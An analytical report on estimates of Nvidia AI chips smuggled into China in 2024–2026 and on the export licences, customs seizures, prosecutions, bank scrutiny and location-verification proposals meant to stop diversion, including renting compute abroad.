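The main evidence for 2025 is the Financial Times investigation *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, which drew on dozens of sales contracts and company filings. It found that several Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May 2025, shortly after Washington restricted the H20. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion of sales, made between April and July, into about 44,000 H100-equivalents. A full year at that pace would come to roughly 175,000, but Epoch AI's combined estimate for 2025 is 480,000. The newspaper's figure was a minimum, so the two are compatible, but most of Epoch AI's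 estimate consists of chips that no reporter has documented.

### Why the combined figure is higher than expected

The estimate based on sales has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the estimate based on missing chips has a median of 530,000. Epoch AI gives more weight to the missing chips because indictments contain firmer numbers. That weighting should produce a combined figure of 600,000 or less, but the published figure is 660,000.

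The reason is that each run of Epoch AI's simulation took one result from each calculation and averaged the two. Suppose each calculation gives 100, 500 or 2,000 with equal probability, so each has a median of 500. Averaging one draw from each gives nine equally likely results, with a median of 1,050, because five of the nine include a draw of 2,000, which brings the average to at least 1,050. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging raises the median and narrows the range.

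Picking one of the two calculations at random in each run, instead of averaging them, would have put the median between 530,000 and 700,000, probably nearer the lower figure. The bottom of the range, instead of being 290,000, would have been between 180,000 and 230,000, the lower ends of the two separate ranges. Averaging is reasonable if the errors in the two calculations are unrelated, because they then partly cancel. But both calculations depend heavily on the same few newspapers, and five of the 12 cases appear in both sets of evidence. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published range, particularly at the low end.

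### The estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its simulation has two kinds of smuggler: shell companies that buy small quantities from resellers, and real cloud companies that act as fronts, buy large quantities from server makers and re-export some of the chips.

CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who mentioned their stock reported an average of about 1,200 processors per server listing and 400 per listing of separate cards. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may have advertised the same servers, and some may have advertised servers they only hoped to obtain, but the listings would not include chips that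 had already been sold.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a later article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | Uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | Not covered | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
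| H100-equivalents, 2025 | Not covered | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, total | Not covered | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates are fairly close, but they share sources, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS. Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for sales per vendor and for the number of vendors in 2024. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both used the Financial Times investigation and the Supermicro case. If CNAS overestimated what a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are too high.

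Some of the difference between the estimates comes from how they convert chips into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counted all 140,000 chips from 2024 as H100s or similar. CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s, which are less than a third as powerful, so the 140,000 chips amount to 103,000 H100-equivalents. With that correction, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or newer.

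ChinaTalk's range is also rougher than it looks, because its ends are the sums of the two years' lower ends and upper ends. Adding them this way is correct only if an overestimate in one year always comes with an equally extreme overestimate in the other.

ChinaTalk had one independent check. A colleague who had not seen the first calculation estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and both calculations gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But this total also includes legal imports, Chinese-made chips and about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, and its range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The match is therefore weak evidence about smuggled chips, because the total would stay within that range even if smuggling were half or twice ChinaTalk's figure.

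### The share that investigators find

Most of the uncertainty in the estimate based on missing chips comes from the detection rate. The table below starts with the 191,000 H100-equivalents left after discounting the two big cases, reduces them by 20% to account for inaccurate reports, and divides the result by different detection rates.

| Share of diverted chips that investigators have found | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
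|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 33% | 460,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The published range for this calculation is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate alone accounts for almost all of that spread. Epoch AI gives two ranges for the rate, 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote.

The median detection rate of about 25% comes from comparisons with other crimes. Epoch AI cites rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and thinks these fit better than rates for drug smuggling because catching one chip smuggler can expose years of earlier orders. That is a sensible reason to assume a higher rate than for drugs, but the rate could still be 15% or 50%. A tax authority can estimate what it misses by auditing a random sample of taxpayers. The equivalent for chips would be to count the servers of randomly chosen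 buyers.

The estimate also depends on whether the detection rate refers to schemes or to chips. Suppose there are two schemes of 100,000 chips each and 100 schemes of 1,000 chips each, and investigators find both of the large ones and ten of the small ones. They have found about 12% of the schemes but 70% of the chips. Orders worth billions of dollars attract attention from auditors, reporters and compliance staff, so the share of chips found could well be higher than the share of schemes found. If Epoch AI's comparisons are closer to the share of offenders caught, its total is too high.

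The public probably knew about a smaller share of 2025's diverted shipments in April 2026 than it will in 2028. BIS put a hold on shipments to the buyer in the Supermicro case long before the indictment made the case public, and Epoch AI notes that other investigations may still be secret.

A report published after Epoch AI's estimate shows that using a fixed rate can be problematic. According to Grunewald, The Information cited two people who know Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, in reporting that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is more chips than are on Epoch AI's whole list, although nobody has established how many of them overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

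If the report is right, it probably makes more sense to raise the detection rate and leave the total roughly where it was, because the model already assumed that three-quarters of the smuggling was undetected, and these chips may be part of that. Keeping the old detection rate would add about 3.3 chips to the total for each newly reported chip (0.8 ÷ 0.245), or nearly 800,000 for this one story. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose in a similar way, from 240,000 to 312,000, when the Supermicro news came out, although no additional chips had been smuggled.

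### What the customs records add

Customs records provide a check that does not depend on a detection rate. Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

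China recorded imports of servers that Malaysia did not report exporting. The gap on the route to Kyrgyzstan ran the other way, with exporters recording goods that never arrived. Smuggling would explain the gap between Malaysia and China, because the importer breaks no law in China and can declare the servers as servers, while the exporter in Malaysia has a strong reason to declare them as something else.

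Malaysian customs officers have caught exporters mislabelling AI servers. In June 2026 they found 72 servers with AI chips, worth about $13 million, declared as computer components, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The servers were awaiting export in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport. Another shipment of servers, worth $12.2 million and in transit between two Asian countries, was declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Exports declared this way would not appear in Malaysia's figures for servers, and goods that only pass through a free trade zone may not appear in its trade figures at all.

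If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled servers with the prices and mix of chips that Epoch AI assumed for Supermicro, it would represent about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of the estimated total. If the values included a smuggler's markup, which can double the price, it would be closer to 90,000 H100-equivalents.

But ordinary trade could explain a large part of the gap. A server assembled in Penang may go to a distributor in Hong Kong and from there to Shenzhen. Malaysia then records an export to Hong Kong, while China may record an import from Malaysia, because customs services often record where a product was made. This trade was large before the smuggling began. In 2022 Malaysia exported $985 million of computers to Hong Kong and $823 million to Singapore, according to the trade-data site OEC. Two years at that rate would be $3.6 billion,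 slightly more than the gap. Not all of those computers were servers, and many surely stayed in Hong Kong or Singapore, so this trade probably does not explain the whole gap.

Some of the servers may also have been legal. China bought nearly $18 billion of H20 chips before the United States restricted them in April 2025, and a server containing H20s could have travelled from Malaysia through Hong Kong with accurate paperwork at every stage. Freight and insurance explain much less of the gap, since they normally add a few per cent to the value of imports and China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's.

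The same rule about where a product was made could also hide smuggling. If a smuggler sends Taiwanese servers through Malaysia and the Chinese importer truthfully declares them as Taiwanese, the servers add nothing to the gap. The timing of the gap is more informative than its size, because innocent routing through Hong Kong should already have produced a gap in 2022, while smuggling should have produced one in 2024.

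Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia surged to $1.87 billion in March 2025, from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The surge had obvious legal causes, since Malaysia was building data centres and buyers were hurrying to import chips before the AI Diffusion Rule, then due to apply from May. Exports in March 2025 alone equalled about half of what China recorded importing from Malaysia in two years. Most of the servers that entered Malaysia therefore either stayed there or left in a way that these figures do not show.

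The trade data are consistent with several hundred thousand smuggled chips, but also with 100,000. They are most useful as evidence against the claim that hardly any smuggling took place.

### Nvidia's answer

In 2025 Nvidia maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* contrasted this position with the healthy black market in China. By October 2026 Nvidia was calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. It was responding to the Israeli security firm Lava, which had identified 32 banned chips in China Telecom's network but could not tell where they physically were.

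Nvidia's newer position may even be compatible with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power but only 3% of the world's. Nvidia is comparing smuggling with its own sales, while the controls are meant to limit China's supply.

Nvidia knows more than outsiders about who bought its chips, so its view deserves some weight. But it wants permission to sell more chips to China, and evidence of widespread smuggling makes that harder to get. It could settle part of the argument by publishing its Megaspeed inventory, with the number of chips found at each site.

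A better reason for caution is that smuggled chips may be less useful than legal ones. Nvidia does not service smuggled hardware, though engineers in China may be able to repair it themselves. ChinaTalk considers it unclear how much of this hardware could work in the large clusters used to train leading models. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing documents show that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, which would mean at least some of the hardware has reached a leading developer. Moonshot disputes the documents.

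### What is known about 2026

None of the three estimates goes beyond the end of 2025, and the evidence since then is fragmentary. Epoch AI thought in April that the break-up of several large operations might reduce the flow of smuggled chips, and that looser American rules might reduce demand for them. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have legally entered mainland China since December 2025, about a seventh of the number of chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025. Chinese companies therefore still had a strong reason to buy on the black market.

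The seizures in Malaysia are weak evidence of how many chips were diverted. If smuggling had continued at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025, 280,000 chips a year at about $31,000 each, it would be worth nearly $9 billion a year, and the June and October shipments together would be about 0.3% of that. The trade might equally be much smaller, in which case their share would be much larger. Prosecutions come years after the smuggling, so the customs records of China and its neighbours will probably show first whether the flow has changed.

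## Checks and licences meant to stop the diversion of AI chips

Governments and companies try to catch chip diversion before a sale, at the border and after delivery. No published study appears to have measured how much any of these efforts has reduced diversion. The evidence consists of scattered seizures, court files, delayed loans and trade figures, and most of it has more than one possible explanation.

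### Inspections after delivery

BIS can send someone to check whether a buyer still has its servers, if the host government agrees. In the early 2020s it had about a dozen officers posted abroad, with one covering all of Southeast Asia. It made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year on every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to chemicals. Its total budget in 2025 was $191 million. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for 2026, and CNAS argues that extra fines would probably cover the increase.

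GAO's *Export Controls*, an old audit, found that in fiscal years 2000 to 2002 the Commerce Department completed checks on 428 of the dual-use licences it had approved for countries of concern, or about 6%. Nearly all of those licences set conditions on how the buyer could use the goods, so in most cases nobody visited the buyer to see whether it was meeting them.

If BIS visited 6% of chip buyers at random, a smuggler with ten front companies would have a 46% chance of at least one visit (1 − 0.94¹⁰). But the smuggler would probably lose only one of the ten, and by then its servers could already be in China.

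BIS could not have drawn that random sample, because until November 2026 a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent needed no licence, so BIS had no application on file showing who had bought what. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips went after the first export (*Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). CNAS has proposed that companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of owner. Random inspections are impossible without such records.

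Smugglers can also prepare for a visit if they know it is coming. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly filled racks with non-working replicas, which takes time to arrange. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares visits to data centres with nuclear inspections and argues that they should be random or at very short notice. An inspector can also expose a replica by asking the operator to switch it on.

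American authorities can track servers without the host government's consent. According to Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, they hid tracking devices in the packaging of selected shipments, and sometimes inside the Dell and Supermicro servers. Unlike an inspection months later, a tracker can show the route as it happens. But investigators have to suspect a shipment before they put a tracker in it, and smugglers have known to unpack everything since the story came out.

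### What sellers ask, and what their staff know

*Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and requires them to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they sell. These contracts are stricter than Malaysian regulations, which do not require data centres to reveal who uses them. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity served the Chinese market. If that is right, a typical operator is close to Nvidia's limit. The limit applies to renting, so a partner could comply with it while servers were smuggled out.

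The sellers' own employees may know things that don't appear on any form, as Supermicro's compliance staff apparently did when they put holds on the suspicious orders. Export control cases often depend on what a seller knew, and a colleague's testimony can show that better than any document. CNAS recommends paying such people to come forward, which looks like the cheapest of the untried ideas. The model is the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which pays an informant 10% to 30% of the penalty and has helped to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion since 2011. CNAS estimates that several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of over $200 million, so an informant in one of them might have earned $20 million to $60 million. Senators from both parties introduced a bill for such a programme in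 April 2025.

### Malaysia's export permit

In July 2025, under American pressure, Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export, transit and transshipment (moving goods from one aircraft or ship to another) of high-performance AI chips of US origin. The requirement gave Malaysian customs officers a clear reason in their own law to stop a server bound for China. Previously, they would mostly have been enforcing another country's law.

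The first publicly known seizure came almost a year later. Officers found the 72 mislabelled servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport on 5 June 2026, with papers that listed Malaysia as a transit destination, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). They found another 30 servers on 15 October. Customs officials believe that one syndicate was behind both shipments and three other attempts, and that it used Malaysia to avoid restrictions on the last leg of the journey, according to Fortune.

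The October servers were worth about $407,000 each and the June ones about $180,000. At the average price Epoch AI uses, a server with eight processors would cost about $250,000, so the syndicate may have switched to newer models.

Smugglers who mislabel servers as computer components won't apply for a permit, so the permit requirement works only when officers open the shipment. Malaysia also requires no licence to import AI chips, so its government has no list of the servers that should be in the country and cannot easily notice when some are missing.

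The two shipments were worth about $25 million, or 0.3% of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling for 2025, but much of that smuggling never went through Malaysia. A fairer comparison is with the unexplained gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records, which averages $1.6 billion a year. The seizures are about 1.6% of that gap. The share would be about 4% if customs stopped all five of the syndicate's attempts and they were as large on average as these two. The gap includes some legitimate trade, which makes these percentages too low, but it may also leave out goods that only pass through a free trade zone, which would make them too high.

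Losing 2% or 4% of shipments to seizures would hardly affect a smuggler's profits. A trader who buys a server for $250,000 and sells it for $500,000 still breaks even if customs seize half of all shipments. With a 20% markup, the break-even seizure rate is about 17%. Seizures can do more harm to smugglers by identifying who is involved, and in both cases customs called in a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment.

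It is unclear whether the names produce any results. Malaysian police opened an investigation in April 2025 into American allegations of diversion through the country, with help from customs, the tax authority and the central bank. The home minister still called the investigation very complex in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). In a separate 2025 inquiry into a Chinese company reportedly using Nvidia servers in Malaysia, the government found no evidence of illicit trade.

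### Prosecutions and cooperation

Prosecutors can charge the organisers of smuggling schemes, whom airport searches usually miss. American prosecutors have charged people in several schemes that ran through Southeast Asia. In August 2025 they accused two Chinese nationals of sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips from a company in El Monte, California, to China through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore. Singapore has charged at least four executives in its own investigation, including the finance chief of a local technology company.

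Prison may deter an executive at a listed American company more than a broker in Shenzhen, who can avoid arrest by staying in China. Because investigations take so long, only cases about earlier shipments could deter smuggling in 2026.

Taiwan, where much of the hardware is made, added Huawei and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, to its export control list in June 2025. Taiwanese companies now need their government's approval to sell to either, but listing companies by name does not stop sales to a newly formed shell company. Taiwanese authorities have also reportedly suspected smugglers of sending Nvidia chips to China through Japan, a route that a policy focused on Southeast Asia could miss.

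The governments say they work together, but their statements about Megaspeed in November 2026 did not match. On 10 November Malaysia's trade minister said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request" from abroad. On 12 November the Singapore authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from the Americans in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed. On 13 November Malaysia's trade ministry said it had not cleared the company, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request. By then American officials had been investigating Megaspeed for about two years.

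Each government could see a different part of the business. The Americans could question Nvidia, Singapore could look at the company's accounts and directors, and Malaysia could enter the data centres and read the customs declarations. Nobody could establish how many servers were missing without evidence from at least two of the three. American investigators had reasons to keep their evidence secret while they built a criminal case, and that secrecy gave Malaysia a reason, or an excuse, to do nothing.

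Enforcement moved faster once Washington acted publicly. When BIS put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List, Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). An Entity List designation stops a company from buying more American hardware. If data centres obey the Malaysian notice, the company also cannot use the servers it already has there. But this makes enforcement harder, because the owner will want to move servers it cannot run.

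### The five-country licence

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changes who has to ask permission. Until then, a seller needed a licence for a buyer in Malaysia only if the buyer had a Chinese parent or one from another restricted country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for every buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Re-exports and sales inside the five countries also need a licence, so a Malaysian cloud company can no longer pass its servers to a local trader without asking BIS. (A separate part of the same rule deals with data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.)

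The new requirement also makes sellers liable for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia without a licence, whoever the buyer is. Under the ownership test, a distributor that sold to a front company could argue that it did not know who was behind it. BIS can also review a buyer before the servers leave, rather than months afterwards as in the Supermicro case. The approved applications will give BIS the list of buyers that it has always lacked for its inspections.

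But a licensing officer sees mostly what the applicant sends. The false leases in the Supermicro case could just as easily have gone into a licence application. The requirement will catch careless fronts more reliably than well-funded ones unless BIS checks the claims against something the buyer doesn't control, such as the electricity supply. BIS needs staff to make those checks.

Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need the new licence, as long as the exporter reports the transactions to BIS. An American cloud company building a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, can therefore keep importing servers while its local competitor waits for approval. The exclusion makes sense for enforcement because American prosecutors can reach an American company's managers and assets at home. It also gives American cloud companies a commercial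 advantage, which the officials who wrote the rule presumably did not see as a drawback.

The exclusion is also an obvious target for smugglers. A front company like the one alleged in the Florida case could claim an American headquarters for its Malaysian subsidiary, and American companies no longer have to register their owners. The ownership test would still apply if the ultimate parent were Chinese, but someone would have to discover who the parent was. The licence's effect may depend on how strictly BIS checks the exporters' reports.

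Smugglers could also move to countries that are not among the five on the list, such as India or Japan. The 50 diverted shipments that C4ADS found in trade records went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. BIS had already required licences for Vietnam since 2023, so buyers may have needed a licence for some of those shipments.

BIS has warned that it may punish governments that tolerate evasion, with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Similar pressure on intermediary countries preceded the sharp fall in European military goods reaching Russia in 2024. Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply with US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026) and asked Washington to explain how the licences would work (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions,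 investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

### The halt in shipments

BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later, with a limited 30-day exemption for goods already in transit, according to Morrison Foerster. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

A week later the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro passed this on to buyers. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Cloud companies complained that BIS had not explained how to apply for licences, and one executive described "sheer chaos in the region", according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore,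 Thailand and Indonesia* (2026).

While the halt lasts, hardly any new servers are arriving in those four countries, so fewer can be diverted through them, but honest buyers also lose supply. The halt also makes the servers already in the region more valuable, including to buyers in China, which has probably increased the temptation to divert them.

The amount of trade at stake is hard to estimate. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, but that figure includes some of its sales to Taiwan and China.

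### What the banks did

Malaysia's government approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved. The projects depend on borrowed money. On 13 November, three days before BIS filed the rule, bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for new data centres in Malaysia had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over the Megaspeed affair, and the industry was expecting new controls.

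Once the rule was in force, lenders began to refuse to release money until borrowers could show a US export licence, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). They also asked to see lists of customers. Three deals show the effect:

- Banks delayed the syndication (the sale of shares in a loan to other lenders) of $6.6 billion for Bridge Data Centres, which serves ByteDance in Malaysia.
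- At least one bank declined to underwrite all of a $372 million loan for Digital Halo, whose Malaysian site serves Alibaba.
- A private credit fund stepped back from lending GMI Cloud $300 million for Nvidia chips in Thailand, where Tencent was the expected customer.

These loans total about 15% of the $48 billion of data-centre lending in Southeast Asia, though a delayed loan may still go ahead.

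A Shanghai-based source told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The source also said that operators had reserved more electricity than they needed, to lock in the price. So some of that capacity would never have been built anyway.

Lenders are useful checkers because their own money is at risk and they can withhold it until they are satisfied, whereas a distributor has usually been paid by the time anyone asks questions. But the loans in trouble were for data centres that openly rented computing power to Chinese companies, a practice that had generally been legal. There is no sign yet that banks have cut off funding to any smuggling operation, and smugglers whose Chinese customers pay up front don't need bank loans.

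### Locating a chip by its response time

Every measure so far depends on someone being in the right place to look. Location verification would let the chip itself supply some of the evidence of where it is. The leading proposal relies on the speed of light rather than GPS. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, GPS signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

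Trusted "landmark" servers stand at known locations. A landmark sends a chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the landmark measures the delay. The signal has to go there and back, and it can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip can be no further away than 150 km for each millisecond of delay.

Suppose a chip's owner says it is in Johor, about 30 km from a landmark server in Singapore. If the server contacts the chip and receives a reply 3 milliseconds later, the chip is within 450 km of Singapore. It therefore cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A reply from there would take about 17 milliseconds at the speed of light, and at least 26 through optical fibre, where signals travel at about two-thirds of that speed.

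If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,500 km away, so it might be in Shenzhen or in Johor on a slow connection. Because an owner can add delay but not remove it, a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is only a reason to look further. Using a relay in Johor would not help a smuggler, because the signal would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back. To fake a fast reply, the smuggler would have to extract the secret key that proves the chip's identity and copy it to a machine in Johor.

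Locating a chip by how quickly it replies to a landmark works less well near a border. Nanning, in southern China, is about 300 km from Hanoi, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Hanoi in 3 milliseconds could still be in Nanning. More landmarks would narrow down the chip's possible location.

A chip's location is also useless unless somebody knows where the chip is meant to be. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 think-tank paper, therefore pairs the method with a registry of chips and their owners. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for a single body to track each chip's intended location, even after several changes of owner. The paper concludes that such a system, backed by physical inspections, would be affordable and generate leads, but has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little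 attention.

The biggest shortcoming is probably that a smuggler can stop chips from responding by keeping them off the internet or blocking the signals. Legitimately held chips that are broken or in storage will not respond either. If a million chips are abroad, smugglers have diverted 30,000 of them, all of those are silent, and 2% of the rest are silent for innocent reasons, there will be about 49,000 silent chips. About 60% of these will have been diverted, compared with 3% of all chips. An inspector who visits the registered addresses of silent chips is therefore 20 times as likely to find a diversion as one who picks addresses at random. The system would make inspectors much more productive but would not replace them, and there are very few inspectors.

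The method also does not show who is using a chip. A processor in Johor would pass every test even if a company in Beijing were renting it over the network.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that can show roughly where its processors are, but customers choose whether to install it, and smugglers won't. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of verification for exported chips. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

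The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. According to Rehman, it would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including signals to the chip and "periodic" inspections, and give it up to a year after the bill became law to require one. Earlier drafts had shorter deadlines. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that Commerce could also choose a statement from the company itself. That would add another signed form to a system that smugglers already use signed forms to evade. In November 2026 Congress was considering adding the bill to the annual defence act, whose final text was due in December.

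The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, but they put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not comment, and Foster wants the bill to pass. Even so, the infeasibility objection looks weak, because Nvidia has announced software that does much the same thing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also points in *The Chip Security Act* to prototypes that already run on H100 chips.

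The objection about trust is stronger. Nvidia says it wants no back doors, kill switches or spyware in its chips, and foreign customers may well avoid hardware that reports to the US government. Supporters correctly answer that the bill expressly does not require any mechanism that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch, but a later law could go further. The IAPS paper itself suggests that regulators might one day combine location checks with the power to lock or slow down chips remotely. Foreign buyers can reasonably expect tighter rules, since the rules have changed almost every year since 2022.

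### Looking for an effect

Some chips still got through after Malaysia introduced its permit. In late 2025, several months after the permit began, Gigabyte shipped its Malaysian customer the system that Bloomberg later traced to Shanghai. Chinese universities were buying restricted chips until at least January 2026, though those chips may have entered China earlier. Neither fact shows how many more would have gone without the permit. In November 2026 BIS still put Malaysia among the countries with a higher-than-normal risk, so it evidently did not think the permit was enough.

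Prices on China's grey market could show whether smuggling was getting harder, because smugglers charge for risk. Western-branded goods became about 25% more expensive for Russian importers after the sanctions. Public evidence on chip prices is thin. CNAS cites a Financial Times report from September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which does not suggest a shortage at the time. There is no consistent public series of prices since then, and the effect of enforcement would be hard to isolate because legal H200 sales, better Chinese chips and rising demand would also have moved prices.

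Trade data offer a better chance of measuring the permit's effect. An economist could check whether the monthly gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade shrank after July 2025, compared with the gap for a neighbouring country that had no permit. But the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, only three months earlier. If the gap was $150 million a month at the start of 2025 and $50 million of that was servers with legal H20s that travelled through Hong Kong, it would fall to $100 million once those sales stopped, even if the permit had no effect. If a scheme as large as the alleged Supermicro shipments ended around July, the resulting drop in the gap could also be mistaken for an effect of the permit.

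The November 2026 licence has a clearer starting date, and the halt in shipments makes a large change likely. If China's recorded server imports from the four countries fall sharply in 2027 while those from India, Japan and Vietnam stay flat, the licence and the halt will probably have cut diversion. If imports from India, Japan and Vietnam instead rise by about as much as the others fall, the smugglers will have moved to those countries.

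## Renting computing power in a third country

Customs searches and location checks don't stop Chinese companies from using computing power abroad, because the chips stay where their owners say they are. A company in Beijing can rent processors in Malaysia, train a model on them and bring home only the model. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents outside China, more than twice the 452,000 it thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. This kind of renting was generally legal until November 2026.

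### Getting the work done abroad

The simplest arrangement is an ordinary cloud contract. The customer's engineers log in from China, copy their data and software to the rented machines and start the training run. When it ends, they download the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which can be downloaded in a little over two hours at one gigabit a second. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put export controls on some model weights, but BIS never enforced it and has now deleted the control category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

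The company can also leave the model in Malaysia and answer its Chinese users from there. The distance adds a few hundredths of a second to each answer, too little for anyone using a chatbot to notice.

A larger customer may lease a whole data centre. The operator buys and owns the servers, and the tenant commits to several years of rent, which can help the operator get a bank loan. The invoice for the chips truthfully names a Malaysian or Thai buyer, even if one Chinese company will use all of them.

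A Chinese company can also set up a subsidiary in the host country to sign the contract, hire staff and pay the bills. Under the 2023 ownership test, the subsidiary needs a licence to buy advanced chips, but until November 2026 it could generally rent them without one.

Training data can be too bulky to send over a network. Moving 100 terabytes through a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than nine days and may attract attention. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, to train a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. The company had signed the rental contract through a Malaysian subsidiary with three local directors and an offshore parent. The drives held ordinary data and no restricted chip entered China, although Tom's Hardware called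 the trip smuggling.

### Why renting was legal

American export law regulates the movement of goods, software and technology, and renting chips remotely does not move them. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also did not count it as an export when an American company let foreigners use, but not download, a program on its server.

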